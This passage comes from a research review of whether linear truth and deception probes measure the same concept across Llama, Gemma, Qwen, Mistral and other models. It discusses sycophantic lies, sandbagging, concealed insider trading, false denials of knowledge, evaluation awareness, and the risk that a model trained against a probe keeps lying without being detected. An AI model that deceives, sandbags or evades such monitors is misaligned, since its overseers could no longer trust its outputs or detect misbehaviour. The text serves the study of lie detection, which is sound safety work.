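If the direction is only a by-product of lying, training a model against the probe may leave it lying as often as before, but without the probe detecting it. Even if the direction does affect behaviour, this training offers limited protection, since the model may learn to lie without using that direction. Ablating Qwen-7B's capitulation direction at every layer left about three quarters of the capitulation in place.

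## What studies of truth and deception directions in several models show

Several research groups have each used a single method to train truth or deception probes in two or more models. Nearly all of them report AUROC, which does not depend on the units or zero point of a probe's scores. Their results therefore mainly help show whether the probes track the same thing in each model (configural invariance), and provide little evidence about whether the scores share units (metric invariance) or a zero point (scalar invariance).

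### From one truth direction to several

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark presented evidence that language models represent the truth of a simple factual statement along a linear direction, which carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Other researchers found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that this happens because models have two directions. One tracks truth in all statements, and the other tracks truth in affirmative statements but reverses in negated ones.

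These results depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on statements about where cities are almost always ranked new true statements of that kind above false ones from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, and only those from the middle layers onward generalised well. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the two directions explain about equal shares of the variance related to truth. The reversing direction fades in later layers, so it seems to reflect a stage of the model's processing. Probes can detect the truth of statements about cities at much earlier layers than the truth of equations such as "37 + 15 = 52".

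A researcher might compare a probe from layer 8 of model A with one from layer 16 of model B because both have an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements. On negated statements, A's probe would rank false statements above true ones and B's would not, so configural invariance would fail even if A and B were copies of the same model. Choosing each model's layer by a common transfer test, such as success on negated statements, is therefore safer than choosing it by accuracy on the training task.

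In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted statements covering five kinds of truth: truth by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, and by common ethical standards. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. The probes succeeded and failed in a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which is modest evidence that they relate to one another in the same way in both models.

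A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on a single kind of truth fails to find them. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, mixed training similarly recovered a truth that one-sided training had missed. But the combined probe can't be tracking truth alone, because it has to score true statements as lies under the prompt to pretend to be dishonest and as honest everywhere else. Under the "knowing falsehoods" definition, true statements made under that prompt would not be lies. The probe may track whether a statement meets the user's expectation, which is close to the compliance that von Klinski and colleagues found in published lie probes.

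### Transfer tables as a rough test of structure

Ying and colleagues can predict almost exactly which probes will transfer. They compare the directions of two probes, w₁ and w₂, with a cosine that takes into account how activations vary among the test texts:

similarity = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂ ÷ √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁ · w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

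The similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores, the same quantity that factor analysis starts from. Each probe's score is w · x plus a constant, so the formula's numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Al Zami and colleagues explain that this correlation predicts transfer so well because, when a dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores almost match the labels. Another probe's correlation with it then mostly reflects how well that other probe separates the classes.

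A table of AUROCs for probes trained on one dataset and tested on another contains some of the information in a correlation table, so comparing such tables across models is a rough configural test. As with any analysis that mixes honest and deceptive texts, a nuisance variable that correlates with the labels can produce the same table in every model.

By this test, the structure changes when developers turn a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues found similar results in Qwen models and suggest that post-training makes models represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood. Labels could explain part of the change, because if both versions read the same replies, an answer that contradicts the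 chat model's belief may not contradict the base model's.

Models can still differ when probes transfer well between datasets in all of them. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained a probe to detect whether that word was right. Every answer appeared once with each word, so the probe could not rely on cues such as answer length. Small nonlinear probes trained on one set of trivia questions had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third.

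They then applied the same probes to the last token of the answer, with no word appended. The probe still worked in Gemma, but was near chance in Llama and not significantly better than chance in Qwen. Gemma may represent an answer's correctness in much the same way at both positions, while the probes in Llama and Qwen may depend on the comparison with the appended word. The tests on new questions did not reveal this difference.

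### Five models that fail in the same way

Deception probes have a poorer record of transfer than truth probes. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B. A contributor to the forum LessWrong later used the paper's texts on three Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The texts came from three scenarios, in which the model plays a role, hides insider trading, or deliberately underperforms on multiple-choice questions.

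For each small model, the contributor trained one probe per scenario and tested it on held-out texts from all three. Within a scenario, the models' average AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.91. Across scenarios, the average of 30 tests was 0.47. That average hides one extreme result. Probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging replies in the wrong order in every model, with the following AUROCs:

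| Model | From role-play to sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

The other 25 tests averaged 0.52.

In all five models, which come from two families, a reply to a sandbagging question is thus probably honest if it resembles role-played deception. Chance would not produce five such values. The probes may well be measuring the same thing in all five models, but it can't be deception, since it is more common in the honest replies. A researcher who looked only at agreement between models might still count this result as evidence for configural invariance.

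The agreement most likely comes from the texts. All five models read the same replies, which the 70-billion-parameter Llama had written, so none of the small models was lying. The role-play texts are free dialogues and the sandbagging texts are multiple-choice answers, and any cue that goes with deception in one set and honesty in the other would reverse the ranking in all five models. The sandbagging labels are also easy to guess. *A deception probe result changed when I averaged different...*, a follow-up by the same contributor, reports that the source of each question (a test of general knowledge or one of hazardous knowledge) predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946.

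The follow-up also shows that a minor choice, which tokens to average over, can change the result substantially. The original probes averaged activations over the whole reply. In Llama-3.2-3B, training and testing on the last four tokens instead raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.577. Replacing each reply with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer raised the AUROC for whole replies to 0.428 and lowered it for the last four tokens to 0.385. If two teams had each studied one model and averaged over different tokens, they could have concluded that the models represent deception in opposite ways.

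Transfer can be poor even without linear probes or borrowed texts. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers collected lies that open-weight models had themselves told in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), an earlier version of the paper by Natarajan and colleagues, recommends that organisations design probes for the specific threats they face instead of seeking a universal detector. If they do, a claim that models share a deception direction will have to specify the kind of deception.

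### One recipe in four sizes of one model

Comparing different sizes of the same model removes some differences in architecture and training. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On ordinary texts, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 at all four sizes. They failed when the style changed, for example to slang or poetry, and those in larger models seemed to do worse. An online summary of the paper gives average AUROCs across eight styles of 0.759 for the 4-billion model and 0.485 for the 27-billion model.

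The difference between sizes came from the probes' training texts. After Kumar added some of the styles to the training data, the probes reached 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they had not seen. Both models contained a signal that probes trained on more varied texts could detect, although the original probes alone would have suggested that the largest model represents deception less robustly than the smaller one.

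Kumar also concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction, partly because one dimension gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. This part of the argument is weak because that dimension was the first principal component, the axis along which activations vary most, and deception need not lie along it. The ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored 0.998. The failure of probes to transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence, and Kumar found that it persisted after accounting for differences in which layer worked best.

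Another possible explanation was that the probes detect the model's uncertainty about its next word. Kumar tested this by removing the part of the activations related to that uncertainty, which changed AUROC by at most 0.004. The probes may still detect the instruction to lie. According to the same summary, a prompt told the models to lie in the cases labelled deceptive, but they answered correctly in 29% to 41% of them. A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC must score those correct answers as deceptive too, so its score apparently depends more on the prompt than on the answer.

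### Persona and knowledge directions in four models

The most informative comparison so far is *The Geometry of Lies*, by Al Zami and colleagues. It uses lies from Liars' Bench that Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-3-27B generated themselves. It builds every direction separately in each model without labelled lies, which avoids fitting a probe to the benchmark.

For the persona direction, each model answered 30 questions in 12 deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and 13 honest ones, such as a fact checker. Another language model judged whether the replies stayed in role. The direction is the average activation for the deceptive roles minus the average for the honest ones.

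The knowledge direction is meant to capture a model denying that it knows something it does know. Al Zami and colleagues inserted identical denials after 60 answerable and 60 unanswerable questions written by the AI model Claude Opus. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The denials are false after the answerable questions, so that side of the direction represents lying.

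In one part of Liars' Bench, models say whether they know the answer to a hazardous question. Nearly all the lies there are denials, so for Llama, checking only whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916. In the strictest test, Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies with honest denials that used identical words or, for Gemma, the same opening sentence.

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
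|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge direction, AUROC | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
| Persona direction, AUROC | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.518 | 0.624 |
| Level that 2.5% of random directions exceed | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Number of lies | 78 | 494 | 435 | 34 |
| Number of honest replies | 112 | 729 | 128 | 85 |

Random directions do surprisingly well because the replies follow different questions, and the activations retain information about those questions that even an arbitrary direction may happen to pick up. Compared with random directions, the knowledge direction succeeds in Llama and Mistral, narrowly succeeds in Qwen and fails in Gemma. The persona direction looked good on much of the benchmark, but it is at or below the random level in all four models once the wording is fixed.

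Success in Qwen is doubtful because the 95% interval for its AUROC, 0.545 to 0.655, includes the random level of 0.584. Results also differ between Llama and Mistral. In versions fine-tuned to deny knowing the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 on those lies in Llama, above the random level of 0.824, but only 0.440 in Mistral, below the random level of 0.765.

### Why the results suggest a configural failure

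The knowledge direction seems to have a clear positive loading on lies about knowledge in Llama and Mistral, a small one in Qwen and perhaps none in Gemma. It may therefore not measure the same construct in every model.

The persona direction combines 15 roles from earlier research with 10 new roles about knowing and denying. Al Zami and colleagues also built a separate direction from each set, and the two sets share no roles. They report both directions' AUROCs on instructed lies for all four models. This gives a clearer view of the structure because it compares the two directions on the same texts.

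| Direction built from | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 earlier roles | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.534 | 0.881 |
| 10 roles about knowledge | 0.980 | 0.937 | 0.648 | 0.209 |

In Llama and Mistral, both directions score lies higher than honest answers. In Gemma, one direction does this and the other scores honest answers higher. In a sample that mixes honest and deceptive texts, the differences between the class averages therefore raise the covariance of the two directions' scores in Llama and Mistral but lower it in Gemma. A single factor could explain this pattern in Gemma only if one loading were negative, so that a high score on the direction from the knowledge roles would indicate lying in Llama and honesty in Gemma. A loading that changes sign is formally a violation of metric invariance, but with its meaning reversed, the direction can hardly be treated as the same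 indicator in both models.

Several rival explanations remain. Gemma's identical-wording test has only 34 lies, so the approximate 95% interval for its AUROC of 0.585 runs from 0.47 to 0.70. That is too wide to tell whether the direction does better than chance in Gemma. The interval excludes Llama's 0.793, but the comparison isn't exact because Gemma's replies share only their first sentence. The small sample doesn't affect the results on instructed lies.

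The choice of layer is a more serious concern. Al Zami and colleagues fixed the middle layer in advance for every model. This prevents them from picking a favourable layer, but the middle layers of different models may not correspond. The next table shows how the results for Gemma change when the layer moves by three. The figures are average AUROCs on other datasets after one dataset is used to set the direction's sign.

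| Layer of Gemma | Persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.425 | 0.419 |
| 31 (middle) | 0.921 | 0.457 |
| 34 | 0.832 | 0.801 |

A wrong sign on one dataset reverses the scores on all the others, so this measure exaggerates changes. Even so, a researcher who had chosen layer 34 would have found that both directions work in Gemma, much as they do in Llama. In Qwen, the persona direction scores near chance until about 70% of the way through the model and then reaches 0.852, although at a layer that Al Zami and colleagues found only by searching for it.

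Poor role-play could also spoil the persona direction. The judge rated 28% of Qwen's replies as fully in role, compared with 69% for Llama, 68% for Mistral and 96% for Gemma. Al Zami and colleagues moved the role description from the system prompt to the user's message and told Qwen to stay in character, which raised its rate to 69%. The persona direction still transferred worse than an ordinary probe (0.469 compared with 0.559), so poor role-play can't fully explain the weak transfer. It also can't explain the knowledge direction's results, because that direction uses no roles.

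The knowledge direction may also partly reflect the topic or phrasing of the questions, since a text classifier could tell the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. That figure fell to 86% for a second set of questions, written as matched pairs, which gave almost the same direction in Llama.

On a separate collection of Gemma's own lies, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.236, but an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions reached 0.932. A probe can therefore detect Gemma's lies, whether from the lying itself or from cues that accompany it. The recipe's failure is best read as a configural failure of these particular indicators at these layers, and it does not mean that Gemma lacks the concept. Researchers can't assume that a probe built by the same steps measures the same thing in a new model.

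In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami and colleagues also set thresholds in Llama that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. On the honest answers in Liars' Bench, the same thresholds flagged 3% along the persona direction and 23% along the knowledge direction. The zero point therefore shifts between kinds of text within a single model, and a comparison between models would have to account for that shift too.

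### Evaluation awareness in six models

Evaluation awareness is a useful comparison because researchers can label a prompt as a test without knowing what the model believes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each model's direction from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model talks either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, then used that direction to distinguish real user conversations from prompts in the MASK benchmark.

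At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models. Random directions did not match this, so the choice of layer alone is less likely to explain the result. Nemotron was an exception to the general pattern, because its AUROC at the last token of the prompt was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in all later ones. Early layers mostly reflect the words themselves, so the direction in Nemotron may respond to vocabulary. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the tokens, Nemotron's middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt, so whether it resembles the other models depends on the choice of tokens, as with the sandbagging texts.

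The six results are compatible with a shared concept, but they can't test for one. Each model has a single indicator, and all the directions come from the same 16 pairs, and Noël found that such directions depend heavily on wording. Across prompts, the probe's scores also barely correlated with a judge's rating of whether the model mentioned a test (below 0.19 in absolute value). At least 93.9% of replies contained no such mention, which leaves little variation for any probe to predict.

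The evidence is stronger within one line of models. Olmo's developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, so Heidari and colleagues could compare directions along the same axes. The cosines between the directions after fine-tuning and after two later stages were at least 0.998. Their cosines with the base model's direction were lower, at 0.72 in the smaller Olmo and 0.83 in the larger one. This agrees with the findings on truth and sycophancy, where the change also came between the base model and its chat version. A cosine near 1 doesn't guarantee equal units or zero points, because the activations can stretch or shift along the direction.

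### What the studies leave untested

No published study appears to have run the configural, metric and scalar tests in sequence on deception probes. Each of the studies above lacks at least one thing the tests require: several indicators for each model, comparable texts, labels based on each model's beliefs, and scores in fixed units. Research on carried probes, such as Alpman and Altun's, has the same gap.

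Al Zami and colleagues scored each model's replies with several directions, which provides most of what a first test of whether the concept means the same thing across models would need. A researcher could run separate factor analyses on the scores for instructed lies and honest answers, treating the four models as independent groups because each wrote its own replies. The researcher would have to leave out the directions that share roles, and could use a supervised probe in their place.

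The table shows how far each study gets. None of them tests metric or scalar invariance.

| Study | Models | Main evidence | Bearing on configural invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | 4 (Llama, Gemma) | In Llama-3.1-8B, early-layer truth probes reverse on negated statements | A mismatch of layers can look like a failure |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-70B, with checks in smaller Llama and Qwen models | Truth probes transfer between most kinds of truth but not to sycophancy, and the gap widens after post-training | Modest support between chat models, evidence against it between base and chat versions |
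| Bhandari and colleagues | 3 (Gemma, Llama, Qwen) | Probes transfer to new questions in all three, but clearly to another token position only in Gemma | Mixed |
| LessWrong test and its follow-up | 5 (Llama, Gemma) | Role-play probes reverse on sandbagging in all five | Models agree, probably on a nuisance |
| Kumar | 4 sizes of Gemma 3 | Near-perfect AUROC in all four, and differences under new styles that varied training removes | Weak support within one family |
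| Al Zami and colleagues | 4 (Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma) | The knowledge direction works in two models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth | Evidence against it for these directions at the middle layer |
| Heidari and colleagues | 6 (Qwen, Olmo, Gemma, Nemotron) | Evaluation prompts are readable in all six, with a different pattern across layers in Nemotron | Compatible with it, but one indicator per model can't test it |
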